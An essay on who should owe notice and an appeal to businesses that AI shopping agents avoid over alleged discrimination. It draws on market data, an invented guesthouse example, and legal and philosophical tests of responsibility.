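# Who should owe notice and appeal when AI agents avoid a business

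## AI shopping agents and the businesses they avoid

An AI shopping agent is software that uses a language model to search for goods or services on someone's behalf, compare what it finds and, with permission, place the order. Meta's Muse, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok all did some version of this by the end of 2026. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its *principal*.

An agent that chooses among businesses leaves some out, mostly for ordinary reasons such as a high price, a booked room or a website that software can't read. Here, *avoidance* means only that an agent leaves a business out of its suggestions or purchases because of alleged wrongdoing, such as turning customers away because of their race. If an avoided business should get notice and a chance to appeal, someone has to send the notice, hear the appeal and pay for both. The plausible candidates are the principal,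 the company that builds the agent, and whoever publishes the rating or blocklist that the agent consults.

### From request to purchase

Requests to shopping agents usually leave out most of what matters. When someone asks for a television, or for a room near the coast on Friday, the agent has to ask about the budget and other requirements. Visa (2026) built a benchmark to test this, running 22 models through 15 shopping tasks. In each task, the model had to learn the customer's requirements through conversation, pick a product that met them, and buy nothing if no product did. The models failed 42.8 percent of the runs. Each model attempted each task three times, and all three attempts succeeded only 34.2 percent of the time. Because the results are this inconsistent, a business can infer very little from one missing order. The same agent may choose it tomorrow when given the same request.

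Once the agent has some idea of what the person wants, it searches the web, a store's product data or a booking site. A business drops out if the agent cannot read its prices and stock. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), published by the fraud-prevention company Forter, warns merchants about this danger (BFCM stands for Black Friday and Cyber Monday). A business also drops out if it keeps agents away, as many large firms do. According to NDTV Profit, a business news outlet, Amazon blocked Muse in September 2026, while eBay, United Airlines and Kohl's restrict or block certain agent activities. Gap and Coach let agents browse but not buy, and Target's systems have blocked some shopping tools by accident. None of this is avoidance, though a firm that locks agents out by mistake may see much the same dip in sales as one that agents avoid.

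The agent draws up a shortlist from the search results and applies conditions before or after doing so. These conditions come from the conversation, preferences the agent has stored, and the company that built it. An accusation of wrongdoing can keep a business off the shortlist in two ways. It can trigger an explicit filter, such as "no hotels with discrimination complaints", which removes the business outright under a written rule that others can look up. Or it can be one of many pieces of text that influence the model's ranking, and push the business down until it drops off the list, in which case there may be no rule to find.

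Forter describes two ways that agents check out. Some use a commerce protocol, a technical standard under which the store hands its checkout over to the agent. Others use the store's ordinary web pages as a shopper would, filling the cart and typing in the address. In the week of 23 November 2026, 80 percent of agent orders on Forter's network were placed through web pages, up from 15 percent in the week of 7 September, before Muse arrived. A business can still lose the sale at this stage if a login or a CAPTCHA check stops the agent.

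The web-page route is also the one Amazon challenged in its suit against the AI company Perplexity, which *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) summarises. Amazon alleged that the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser logged in to customers' accounts, compared products and submitted orders, with requests that resembled ordinary browsing. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, held that Amazon was unlikely to win under the computer-access statutes it had invoked. The court called the agent "a tool, not a person" for the purposes of the federal statute. The ruling does not settle who is responsible for an agent's choice among sellers.

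Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes a system for the last step, payment, in which the agent submits a spend request, the person approves it on a phone or on the web, and the agent receives a one-time card or payment token. With Muse, Stripe has the person approve the purchase total in the chat. In both cases the person approves the purchase after the agent has picked the seller, and the approval step need not mention the sellers that the agent passed over. Those sellers have no failed visit or abandoned cart in their own records either, so the avoidance leaves little trace.

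### How much agents buy

AI agents placed a very small share of orders in late 2026. NDTV Profit reports that the consulting firm Bain puts their share at 0.4 percent of transactions worldwide and 0.2 percent of transaction value. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) cites another Bain analysis, from November, in which AI assistants account for less than 1 percent of retailers' web traffic. Some firms get almost no orders from agents. In the week around Halloween, agents booked four Uber rides and 500 Uber Eats orders out of about 320 million rides and orders, or fewer than two in a million (etailment, *Uber Eats*, 2026). Uber's chief executive pointed out that booking a ride in the app takes about 50 seconds, so an agent can save little time.

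Reported growth in agent shopping is very large, but the figures are hard to use because they lack absolute numbers. Forter reports that agent orders from 26 to 30 November ran at 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season, but gives neither count. Stripe's figures, relayed by Inc. Russia (2026), show daily spending through its agent wallet up almost eighty-fold between early September and mid-November, again without totals. Both companies earn money when agents shop. Their figures also fit poorly with Bain's. Bain gives agents a 0.4 percent share of transactions and a 0.2 percent share of value, which implies that an agent's purchase is about half the usual size, whereas Forter puts the average agent order at $218 against $98 for a direct purchase. Forter sees only its own merchants, which may explain the difference, but neither figure is a sound basis for concluding much more than that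 agent shopping is small and growing. In the latest week Stripe reported, flights, hotels and other travel made up more than 40 percent of spending through the agent wallet, so booking a place to stay is closer to how people use these agents than booking a taxi.

Forecasts vary even more widely, largely because they measure different things. eMarketer forecasts that agents will complete $1.44 billion of US online retail sales from end to end in 2026, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026). Digiday also reports that Salesforce predicted AI and agents would influence $75.8 billion of online sales worldwide in Cyber Week alone. "Influence" covers any purchase in which AI played a part, including those where a person read a chatbot's suggestions and then shopped as usual.

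Influence is still closer to the right measure for avoidance, because many more people will let an agent narrow their choices than will let it spend their money. IT-Online's *Consumers want AI to help with shopping, not make purchase decisions* (2026) reports a January 2026 Gartner survey of 322 US consumers, in which 31 percent would let AI narrow the choice of household supplies, but no more than 11 percent would let it decide in any category. PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* reports that 6 percent would let an agent make a purchase on its own. The answer depends heavily on the wording, as Okta, an identity-management company, got 31 percent when it asked how likely people were to let an agent complete a purchase without reviewing it first. In Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026), the independent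 analyst Andrew Lipsman says people usually use AI to discover products and track deals, then click "buy" themselves. A business that the agent left off the shortlist loses those sales too, and Bain's 0.4 percent does not include them.

How much the shortlist matters depends on what the business sells. PYMNTS's *From Prompt to Purchase* estimates that nearly 61 million US consumers now begin their research for online purchases with AI. Yet 59.7 percent of respondents' latest AI-assisted purchases ended on Amazon, and only 2.5 percent of buyers named a direct link from the AI tool as their main reason for buying where they did. Shoppers who want a particular television take the agent's advice about which one to buy, then choose the seller by price and habit. A shop that sells widely available televisions therefore depends less on an agent's choice of seller than the 61 million figure might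 suggest. A small guesthouse depends on the shortlist more, because its rooms are sold only by the guesthouse or on its behalf. If the agent leaves it out, most guests who rely on the agent will never learn that it exists.

None of the press reports, vendor studies and legal commentary cited here describes an agent avoiding a firm over alleged discrimination, so the question of who should owe notice and appeal concerns possible future cases. The lack of a reported case is only weak evidence that this has never happened. PYMNTS found that no merchant in its study could fully connect AI visits to completed purchases, and a firm that agents avoid has no such visits to track.

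*Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*, by law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher in The Regulatory Review, is the closest discussion. They argue that an agent becomes "a form of market infrastructure" once it decides which sellers to prioritise. Their main worry is a retail platform whose agent favours the platform's own goods. They discuss boycotts from the shopper's side, and want every agent to have an off button so that people can make politically significant purchases themselves. They also want regulators to act before these systems become hard to redesign, with rules that expire unless lawmakers renew them. That is a decent reason to work out the duties toward avoided businesses now, while agents still place few orders, and to treat the answer as provisional.

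### A guesthouse that loses its agent bookings

The example used throughout is an invented guesthouse with ten rooms. It takes 200 one-night bookings a month at $150 each, for $30,000 in sales. Agents bring in 60 of those bookings, either by paying for the room or by proposing the guesthouse to a guest who then books it. That 30 percent share is far above any share of agent purchases reported for 2026, so the example describes a possible future market.

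Then several people accuse the guesthouse of turning away guests because of their race. Agent bookings fall from 60 a month to 10, while the other 140 bookings are unchanged. The guesthouse loses 50 × $150 = $7,500 in sales a month. If it keeps 40 percent of the price of a booking after paying the costs that each guest adds, it loses $3,000 a month in profit. New guests will not simply take the empty rooms, because the guesthouse already had rooms to spare, selling 200 of roughly 300 room-nights a month before the accusation.

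The truth of the accusation is deliberately left open because a procedure has to work for both innocent and guilty guesthouses, and whoever runs it does not know at the outset which kind has written in.

The fall could have any of four causes:

- (A) Principals told their agents to avoid the guesthouse. They had read about the accusation, or heard of it from friends, and did not want to give the place their money.
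- (B) The agent developer set a *default rule*, that is, a rule on which businesses to avoid that applies unless the principal changes it. This one excludes lodgings that face an open accusation of discrimination, and most principals have never looked at the setting.
- (C) The agents consult a blocklist, and the guesthouse is on it.
- (D) The model picked up an old news story about the guesthouse, from its training data or from a web search, and ranked the place lower. Nobody decided anything.

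In each case, the owner sees only that 50 bookings are missing. The owner cannot identify the cause from the ten that remain, since they could come from principals who never heard the story, principals who switched the default off, agents that do not use the blocklist, or models that happen to choose differently. The owner cannot even be sure that the accusation caused the drop, because a cheaper rival or a new security check on the booking page could have a similar effect. The causes can also combine, such as when a developer's default rule is to consult somebody's blocklist.

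### The candidates and what they might owe

In case A, the natural candidate is the principal, who made the choice and whom some retailers' terms already treat as having authorised whatever the agent buys. In case B, it is the *agent developer*, the company that builds and supplies the agent. A different company may have made the underlying language model, so a complaint about the model's behaviour may concern that company. In case C, it is the *list provider*, meaning anyone who publishes ratings, alerts or blocklists that agents consult about businesses, such as a review site, a campaign group or a data vendor. Case D has no particular candidate and is the most likely to complicate a neat division of responsibility.

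"Notice and appeal" is shorthand for several procedures, which fall at different moments and need different things from whoever provides them.

*Notice* means telling a business that an agent is avoiding it or will avoid it, why, and where the business can contest this. Telling the guesthouse that "some agents may not show your property" would not be enough, because the message gives no reason and no place to contest the avoidance. The sender of a proper notice has to know that the avoidance is happening and why, and in case D there may be no one who knows this.

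A *right of reply* is the chance to answer an allegation before anyone acts on it or publishes it. This is the guesthouse's most valuable protection because it comes before the first lost booking. But it also delays the warning to travellers whom the guesthouse might in fact turn away at the door.

An *appeal* is a request that someone review an avoidance decision or a listing already made and reverse it if it is wrong. If the avoidance continues during the review, the guesthouse loses another $3,000 each month, so a four-month appeal costs it $12,000 even if it succeeds. An appeal also requires a decision to review, which exists in cases A, B and C but not in case D.

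*Correction* is the removal of a wrong allegation from every list, data store and agent that uses it. An appeal can succeed without correction. In case C, for example, the blocklist provider might accept the guesthouse's evidence and delete the entry while the agents keep using a copy of the list that their developer downloaded the month before. The guesthouse's agent bookings would then stay at ten despite the successful appeal.

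## Tests for deciding who owes a procedure

The word "owe" has three senses here that are easy to confuse. Someone may have a moral duty to hear the guesthouse out, so that refusing would be wrong even if the law allowed it. Someone may have a legal duty, which a court or regulator can enforce. Or someone may have this role because the system works better when one particular party has the job and knows it.

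The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) includes a familiar example of moral responsibility, in which a person sees someone drowning. Most of us would blame that person for walking on, even where the law doesn't require strangers to attempt a rescue. A lifeguard's duty comes instead from the job, which the pool assigns in advance so that a rescue doesn't depend on who happens to be nearby.

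People often confuse responsibility with liability, especially liability to pay compensation, according to an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. The distinction matters here because a list provider could be responsible for answering the guesthouse's complaint without being to blame for the accusation or owing anything for the lost bookings. Deciding who should send notices and hear appeals is mainly a matter of assigning a role. Morality and law still limit the choice, since it would be unfair to give the role to a party with no connection to the decision, and a company can drop a purely voluntary role as soon as it becomes expensive.

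### Whether anyone owes a business an explanation

On one view, nobody owes the guesthouse anything when an agent avoids it, because the agent only carries out the traveller's choice more quickly. A traveller who stays next door instead owes the owner no explanation. The owner has no right to the traveller's money, so the traveller takes nothing from the owner by going elsewhere, even if the reason is a false rumour. A duty to give reasons would also make people reveal their politics or religion to shopkeepers.

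This is right about one traveller. A lost booking costs the guesthouse $60 in profit, and the next traveller may have heard a different story or none at all. When people decide separately, the guesthouse loses only some of its bookings to a false rumour. But a default rule or a blocklist repeats the same mistake in every agent that uses it. The guesthouse then loses 50 bookings a month because of one judgement, and whoever made that judgement has a power over the guesthouse that no single traveller has.

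US antitrust law supports this kind of distinction. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Exchange ordered its members to remove their private telephone lines to two Texas securities dealers. By Justice Goldberg's account, it gave no notice and no reason. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this was a group boycott, which deprived the dealers of a service they needed to compete. The Exchange's statutory duty to regulate itself did not justify refusing the notice and hearing that the dealers had requested.

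The comparison with shopping agents is loose. The Exchange acted together with its members, whereas a developer that writes a default rule may be acting alone. People who never open the settings have not agreed to boycott anyone. *Silver* gives some support to the idea that a collective refusal calls for more procedure than an individual one, but it probably gives the guesthouse no legal claim against a developer.

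The reply is also weaker in case A, where principals heard about the accusation and made up their own minds. The philosopher Waheed Hussain has argued that consumer pressure for social change should respect procedural limits. But the principals decided separately, even if they all read the same article, so no one could review a single judgement that led to the missing bookings.

### Five tests and their weaknesses

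If the guesthouse is entitled to some procedure, someone must owe it. There are five plausible tests for deciding who, and each gives the wrong answer in some cases.

The most obvious test is who *controlled the decision*. Philosophers usually make some control over the outcome a condition of moral responsibility, along with knowledge of the likely consequences and freedom to act otherwise. If the developer wrote the rule that excludes the guesthouse, it is fair to expect the developer to explain it. But the developer could easily make its principals appear to be in control. It could show each principal a box marked "avoid places accused of discrimination", already ticked, and then argue that the principal made the choice. Anyone applying this test would need to know how many principals untick the box.

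Notice has to include a reason, which is an argument for placing the duty on whoever *knows the reasons*. But this test rewards ignorance, since a developer that keeps no record of why its agents drop hotels would owe less than a competitor that keeps one. In *Designing Responsibility*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017) accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. By that standard, the duty should extend to anyone who could have learned the reasons with reasonable effort.

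Even then, the party that knows the reasons may not be the one that makes the decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes US judges who used risk scores in parole and sentencing decisions without fully understanding how the software calculated them, partly because the algorithm was proprietary. They could not have explained the scores behind their decisions. A developer whose agents follow someone else's blocklist is in much the same position.

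Another test is who *can reverse the decision*, because an appeal is useless if the person hearing it cannot change anything. In case C, the list provider can delete the entry, and the developer can tell its agents to ignore it. But a party that can reverse a decision may not be able to judge it. The developer could restore the guesthouse in a minute without knowing what happened at the front desk. If it had to hear appeals it could not investigate, it might grant them all or refuse them all.

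The test of who can *prevent errors most cheaply* comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who developed it for accident law. The party that passes it is the "cheapest cost avoider". Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, want people to weigh an activity's benefits against its costs to society. When it is uncertain whether the benefits are worth the costs, they would charge the party best placed to find out. For accidents and pollution, this suggests charging whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. According to Pardolesi and Tassone in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, Calabresi wanted to minimise the total cost of accidents, avoiding accidents, spreading risk and administration.

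Suppose it costs $200 to investigate the accusation against the guesthouse properly. A list provider would pay that once. If ten developers each investigated, they would spend $2,000 in total to learn the same thing, and 50 principals would spend $10,000. The list provider is therefore probably the cheapest avoider in case C.

When nobody can tell who the cheapest avoider is, Calabresi and Melamed would charge the party that can most easily persuade the cheapest avoider to act. This might be the developer, which can stop using a list whose publisher doesn't check its entries. The guesthouse has no contract with the publisher and may not even know its name.

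The weakness of Calabresi's test is that the cheapest avoider may be the guesthouse. Recording why it refused each guest would cost it far less than anyone else would spend finding out later. The test would then make an innocent ten-room guesthouse bear the cost of false accusations. Calabresi and Melamed do not think efficiency alone settles such matters. They also consider a rule's effect on the distribution of wealth, along with other reasons of justice.

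The last test is whether a party is *free of a conflict of interest*, since someone who gains from one outcome is a poor judge of the appeal. All three candidates have something at stake. A principal would be reviewing their own choice, and a list provider that reverses an entry admits a fault in its product. The developer may earn commission from rival lodgings, and even if it doesn't, it works for travellers. The law professor Rory Van Loo, in *Consumer Agents* (2026), suggests that the law may want to impose a fiduciary duty, a strict duty of loyalty, on some of those who help consumers, because people may trust them too much or be unable to assess their work. Such a duty would be good for travellers, but it would make the developer less suitable as a neutral judge between them and a business they distrust.

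An outsider would be more neutral but would at first know nothing about the guesthouse, the list or the agent. Thompson sees the same tension in organisations, where overseers need both independence and knowledge that tends to come from closeness to insiders. Independence can also be incomplete. One of his examples is the bipartisan US commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which declined to judge individual officials. A co-chair later explained that a list of bad actors would have split the commission. Conflicts of interest matter less for notice than for appeals, because a biased sender can still send an accurate notice.

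### The problem of many hands

Thompson uses the term *problem of many hands* for cases where so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to say who is responsible. A standard example from computing is the Therac-25, a radiation treatment machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The causes included software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports. Researchers who analysed the accidents found it hard to blame any one person.

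The guesthouse could lose its bookings in a similar way, though with much lower stakes. A guest posts an accusation, a local newspaper repeats it, a list provider copies the newspaper, a developer has its agents consult the list, and a principal never looks at the settings. Each of them did something fairly ordinary and can name someone else who did more.

They can also claim that the result would have been the same without them. Suppose two blocklists contain the same false entry, and agents avoid any business that appears on either. Deleting either entry alone would change nothing, so each provider can say that its own made no difference. Thompson points out that if this excuse works for one person, it works for everyone, which would leave nobody responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the result had nothing else been enough to produce it.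 Without the second blocklist, agents would avoid the guesthouse only because of the first. The reverse is also true, so both providers helped cause the avoidance.

Even with better rules about causes, each person's share of the blame may be small compared with the harm. Thompson therefore proposes appointing overseers in advance to watch for faults in how an organisation works and correct them or recommend changes. The overseers owe this work because of their role, so if a foreseeable fault goes uncorrected, it is clear who failed to do their job, however many people contributed to the harm.

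His examples are mostly large organisations and public agencies, where somebody has the authority to create such a post. No single body is in charge of the newspaper, the list provider and the developer, so a law would have to create the post, or the three would have to agree to it in a contract that the newspaper has little reason to sign.

### Applying the tests to the guesthouse

The table applies the five tests to the four possible causes of the guesthouse's lost bookings.

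| Test | A: principals' own choices | B: developer's default rule | C: blocklist | D: model influenced by an old story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controlled the decision? | Each principal | The developer, although principals could change the setting | The list provider for the entry, the developer for using the list | Nobody decided, but the developer and the model's maker had some influence |
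| Who knows the reasons? | Each principal, for their own choice | The developer knows the rule but perhaps not the facts | The list provider | Probably nobody |
| Who can reverse it? | Each principal, for their own bookings | The developer | The list provider for the entry, the developer for its own agents | The developer, in part |
| Who can prevent errors most cheaply? | Unclear, perhaps whoever published the story | The developer | The list provider | Unclear, perhaps the developer |
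| Who is free of a conflict of interest? | Not the principals | Not the developer | Not the list provider, but perhaps the developer | Perhaps nobody, since the developer would have to pay for a fix |

The tests come closest to agreeing in case B. The developer wrote the rule, can explain and change it, and can most easily make it more accurate. The only objection is that the developer would be judging its own work.

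In case C, the list provider knows why the guesthouse is on the list, but the developer decided that being on the list would matter. Either could claim that the other made the real decision. The EU's highest court faced a similar split over credit scores in its SCHUFA judgment, and held that producing a score can itself be the decision if lenders rely on it heavily. If the developer's default rule is to consult the blocklist, the developer can tell the guesthouse which rule excluded it, but only the list provider can give the evidence for the listing.

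Case A is harder than it looks. The principals control their own choices, know their reasons and can change their minds, but the guesthouse would have to find 50 strangers a month and persuade them one at a time, to recover $60 in profit from each.

Case D is worse because there is no decision to review. The developer might help by telling its agents to disregard old accusations, but it would first have to discover that an old accusation was the problem.

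People disagree about who should owe notice and appeal partly because they treat the two as one job. Whoever gives notice most needs to know the reasons for the decision, while whoever hears an appeal must be able to reverse the decision and have little to gain from refusing.

### How much procedure is worth having

The procedure could be anything from a form letter to a full hearing, whoever provides it. The US Supreme Court faced a similar choice in a case about disability benefits. A state agency had concluded from medical reports and other information that George Eldridge was no longer disabled. It told him by letter and let him reply in writing, but his benefits stopped without a hearing. He argued that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing before they stopped.

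Writing for the Court, Justice Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, ruled against him and gave three factors to weigh:

- the private interest that the decision affects;
- the risk that the existing procedure will harm that interest by mistake, and the probable value of extra safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

Some of the reasons Eldridge lost do not apply to the guesthouse. He would have received back pay if he had won later, but nobody will pay the guesthouse for rooms that stood empty. His claim depended mostly on medical reports, which can be judged well in writing. A dispute about why a guest was refused a room often depends on whom to believe, and the Court had already found written submissions unsatisfactory for such cases. Powell also gave weight to how long a wrongful loss could last. Eldridge's route to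 a decision after a hearing took more than a year, and a year's avoidance would cost the guesthouse $36,000.

Constitutional due process limits what governments do, so *Mathews* gives the guesthouse no rights against a developer, a list provider or a traveller. It can still help identify what to weigh, if the government's interest is replaced by the interests of travellers and of the companies that would pay for the procedure. Travellers may care a great deal about not giving money to a business they believe is racist.

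The second factor lends itself to arithmetic. Suppose that 15 percent of the businesses on a blocklist are there wrongly, and that reviewing each listing would cut this to 5 percent. A wrong listing costs a business like the guesthouse $3,000 a month and lasts six months, or $18,000 in all. The value of review per listed business is then

(0.15 − 0.05) × $3,000 × 6 = $1,800.

Review would save ten innocent businesses out of every hundred listed, avoiding $180,000 in losses, or $1,800 per review. A $300 review is therefore well worth having, but a $2,500 review costs more than it saves. In a part of the opinion reproduced by FindLaw, Powell accepted that the cost of a safeguard can at some point outweigh its benefit, though he added that financial cost alone does not decide the matter.

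The $1,800 figure depends on when the review happens and how much business agents bring. If agents avoid the guesthouse during a two-month review, the review prevents only four months of losses and is worth $1,200. Agents bring the guesthouse 30 percent of its bookings. If they brought only 0.4 percent, the share Bain estimated for transactions worldwide, the guesthouse would get less than one agent booking a month. If avoidance cut those bookings by the same proportion, review would be worth about $24. A rule that made sense for the guesthouse could therefore cost far more than it saves for most businesses today.

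Error rates are also hard to measure. In *Mathews*, the parties' figures for how often reviewers reversed the agency ranged from 58.6 percent to 3.3 percent, depending on whether they counted only certain appealed decisions or took an overall rate. A list provider could produce a similar range from its own records. The businesses that appeal are not a random sample, and some that don't appeal will be innocent. Checking a random sample of all listings would give a better estimate.

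The sum also leaves out several gains and losses. Some of the guesthouse's missing guests stay at another guesthouse nearby, so the town loses less than the owner does. But six bad months could close a small business for good, which would cost the owner much more than $18,000.

The most serious omission is the harm to customers whom a listed business really does turn away. A review can make mistakes in a business's favour. Suppose that for every hundred listings, review rightly clears ten innocent businesses but wrongly clears five guilty ones, each of which turns away two guests a month because of their race. Over six months, those five would refuse 60 people a room. The $180,000 that review saves works out to $3,000 for each person refused. If being turned away is worse than losing $3,000, review does more harm than good, even before counting what it costs to run.

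The more guilty businesses review cleared, the lower that threshold would be. The threshold does not measure how much harm the refusals do. Calabresi and Melamed count harms of this kind as costs, but they acknowledge that putting a money value on some of them would seem callous. Whoever sets the standard of proof for an appeal still has to weigh those harms against the harm to innocent guesthouses, because a standard that is easier for innocent guesthouses to meet is usually easier for guilty ones too.

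## Placing the duty on the person the agent works for

When an agent looking for a room avoids a guesthouse, the traveller it works for seems the obvious person to answer to the guesthouse, since the agent is spending the traveller's money. The argument depends on three claims: that the agent acts on the traveller's authority, that it leaves out the guesthouse because of the traveller's values, and that people who punish a business should answer for the punishment. If all three are true, the traveller owes the guesthouse an explanation and a hearing.

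### What authorising an agent commits a person to

The law of agency supports the claim about authority, at least for purchases. If a human travel agent books the guesthouse at a traveller's request, the contract binds the traveller, who has to pay for the room. An AI agent is software, so it isn't an agent in this legal sense, but the result is usually much the same because a person who uses a tool to place an order has still placed it.

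Some retailers spell this out in their terms. TechSpot reports that Target did so in March 2026, before launching a shopping assistant that runs on Google's Gemini. Futurism's *Damaged Goods* quotes the main clause, under which the agent's purchases are "considered transactions authorized by you". ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks companies' terms, records that Target does not guarantee the agent will act exactly as the shopper intends. Shoppers must review what the agent does and promptly report anything they believe they did not authorise.

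Retailers have a practical reason to want such a clause. When a cardholder disputes a payment, the card issuer generally refunds the money first. It may then pass the loss to the merchant, unless the merchant can show that the customer authorised the payment. *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), from the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, warns that merchants lack an accepted way to prove this when an agent started the payment. Target's clause therefore helps determine who pays when an agent buys the wrong product.

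When an agent passes over the guesthouse, there is no payment to dispute and no contract to enforce. Authorising someone to buy things creates obligations to the sellers they buy from, but not normally to other sellers. The duty to review the agent's activity doesn't help the guesthouse either, because a place the agent never proposed won't appear in anyone's order history.

Target's refusal to guarantee that agents do what shoppers intend also weakens the claim about values. In case A, where travellers told their agents to avoid the guesthouse, the avoidance reflects their values. In case B, it reflects a default rule that most of them have never seen. If 45 of the 50 travellers who would have booked never opened the settings, making them answer to the guesthouse would mean asking them to defend a rule they had never read. They could perhaps have checked, and Target does tell shoppers to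 review their settings regularly, but not checking is a small fault compared with writing the rule, which the developer did knowing its effect. In case D, where an old story influenced the model, the travellers have even less to explain.

### Whether people who punish a business must follow a procedure

That leaves the travellers in case A, who did choose to avoid the guesthouse. Waheed Hussain's *Is Ethical Consumerism an Impermissible Form of Vigilantism?* (2012) gives the most developed argument that such people have procedural duties. Fink and Schubert's *The Morality of Price/Quality and Ethical Consumerism* sets out his argument in detail before attacking it.

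Hussain thinks that a good change can come about in a bad way. If a rich person bribes officials to spend more on healthcare for the poor, the new policy may be an improvement, but the bribe is still wrong. Buying power also lets people change society, and Hussain argues that they should use it that way only under conditions like those that govern lawmaking. He exempts people who shop for price and quality, because the market's large benefits depend on such shopping.

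Stanford CDDRL's *Is Ethical Consumerism a Form of Vigilante Justice?* illustrates why the procedure might matter whatever the cause. If consumers may use their buying power to make companies treat animals better, they might also be entitled to boycott pharmacies that sell the morning-after pill, which is one of Hussain's own examples. Many people would welcome one of these campaigns and hate the other, so a rule that both sides could accept has to cover how people apply the pressure.

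Hussain permits consumers to press for social change only if they meet six conditions:

- The pressure does not deprive anyone of basic liberties.
- It aims to make significant progress on an agenda that rests on a reasonable view of the common good.
- The formal democratic process has not already addressed the issue.
- A suitably representative and deliberative process guides the pressure.
- That process produces standards and arguments that could be a basis for future legislation.
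- The overall effort aims to raise awareness of the issue and, if necessary, to get it onto the legislative agenda.

The travellers in case A would struggle to meet these conditions. They have not deliberated with anyone, and a private instruction to an agent raises no awareness. The condition about the democratic process is even harder to meet, because US law already bans racial discrimination by hotels. Taken literally, it would stop people from using their buying power against a guesthouse that breaks the law but let them use it against one that is merely unpleasant. Hussain's worry about vigilantism explains the condition, since vigilantes punish crimes privately, but the result is odd for travellers who see that nobody is enforcing the law.

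None of the six conditions requires consumers to notify the business. A campaign could publish its reasons in a newspaper without writing to the owner. The condition about deliberation gives the guesthouse owner a stronger claim to be heard, since a process that left out the owner's side would not be very deliberative. So Hussain's argument supports the owner's right to reply to an organised campaign better than it supports requiring a letter from each traveller.

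It also covers fewer people than it might seem to, because Hussain applies the conditions only to consumers who want to give others an incentive to change. He leaves out those who just want to avoid complicity or express a view. Many of the travellers in case A just don't want to give the place their money. A Black traveller who fears being turned away at midnight wants a bed for the night. Any of these people could give the same instruction, "no hotels with discrimination complaints", and the agent may have no way to tell their reasons apart.

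Fink and Schubert think it is a mistake to rely on motives at all. On Hussain's view, a boycotter who violates the conditions could fix the problem by no longer caring about other people and shopping only for price and quality, which is hardly a moral improvement. Motive is also a poor guide to effect, because one lost sale makes almost no difference to a large company, whatever the customer's reasons. They conclude that Hussain's premises commit him to applying the conditions to purchases that in fact contribute to social change, and that he would have to go by the effects a consumer could foresee.

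This revised test places little burden on the individual traveller and much more on a developer that writes a default rule, because only the developer can foresee a large effect.

In *Ethical Consumerism: A Defense of Market Vigilantism*, Kate MacDonald and Christian Barry (2018) reject the charge of vigilantism in a different way, by defending the practice. They place consumer pressure, such as threatening to withhold purchases because of a company's wrongful conduct, alongside political activism, volunteering and donations as ways to try to change the world for the better. The comparison is awkward for Hussain, because few people think that a volunteer must first set up a representative process. He could answer that volunteers don't usually threaten anyone's income, but political activists sometimes do, and they don't normally need their target's permission. The defence seems right for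 a single traveller, but less convincing for a campaign that could close a ten-room guesthouse over a false story.

US constitutional law gives boycotters strong protection. In 1966, Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, began a boycott of white merchants to press civic and business leaders to accept a list of demands for racial equality. The merchants sued, and the Mississippi courts held participants liable for the merchants' losses. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware Co* (1982), the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected the nonviolent elements of the boycott, and that participants owed no damages for the consequences of nonviolent, protected activity. It also ruled that a person was not liable just for regularly attending the local NAACP's meetings, or for standing outside the stores to record the names of Black customers.

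A law that made travellers explain their political reasons for avoiding the guesthouse would therefore probably face a constitutional challenge. *Claiborne* doesn't settle the outcome, because the case was about damages, which are a heavier burden than a duty to send a message. The boycott was also public, so the merchants, unlike the guesthouse's owner, knew why their customers had left. The ruling limits only what the state may do to boycotters, so it is consistent with Hussain's view that some boycotts are morally wrong.

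### What notice would require of a household

Even travellers who are willing to explain usually know only what they read in the newspaper. A proper investigation costs $200, which is more than the room, so nobody planning a single night away would pay for one. An honest notice would say something like "I read that you turn guests away, and I believed it." The owner could send a good answer, but the traveller couldn't check it and would probably have already slept somewhere else.

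A signed notice also tells the owner who the traveller is and what they believe, and may reveal their race or religion. The risk is worst for someone the guesthouse really did turn away. If that person tells an agent never to book the place again, a duty of notice would put them back in touch with the owner they accuse. The owner might send a lawyer's letter or complain to the traveller's employer. A list of names can be used to put pressure on people. In Claiborne County, store watchers took the names of Black customers who broke the boycott, and those customers faced social pressure after others learned who they were. A guesthouse that received signed notices would have a similar list of the people avoiding it.

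Travellers could leave their names out, but then the guesthouse would have nobody to reply to unless the developer relayed messages. They could also avoid the duty by falsely telling the agent that the guesthouse is too expensive, so only people who are frank about their reasons would have to write to the owner.

### Notices that the agent sends itself

The agent could do this work. In case A, it has the traveller's instruction, so it can write the notice in a second, leave out the traveller's name and forward any answer. This removes most of the burden on the traveller and some of the danger.

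The trouble is the number of messages. An agent proposes many more places than it books, and each time it leaves out the guesthouse it would owe a notice. Suppose that one booking used to follow from every 40 searches in which agents proposed the guesthouse. The 50 missing bookings then correspond to

50 × 40 = 2,000 searches a month,

and therefore to 2,000 notices. Reading them at a minute each would take the owner 33 hours. Answering them at three minutes each would take another 100 hours, which is most of a full-time job in a business with ten rooms.

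The owner would also learn little from the messages, because most would be nearly identical. The owner could not tell whether 2,000 travellers had read one article or new complaints were coming in. The most useful message might come from a guest who gives the date the front desk refused them a room, because the owner could look into that, but it would be easy to miss among the rest. A rival could send fake notices, and a swindler could offer to make the notices stop for a fee.

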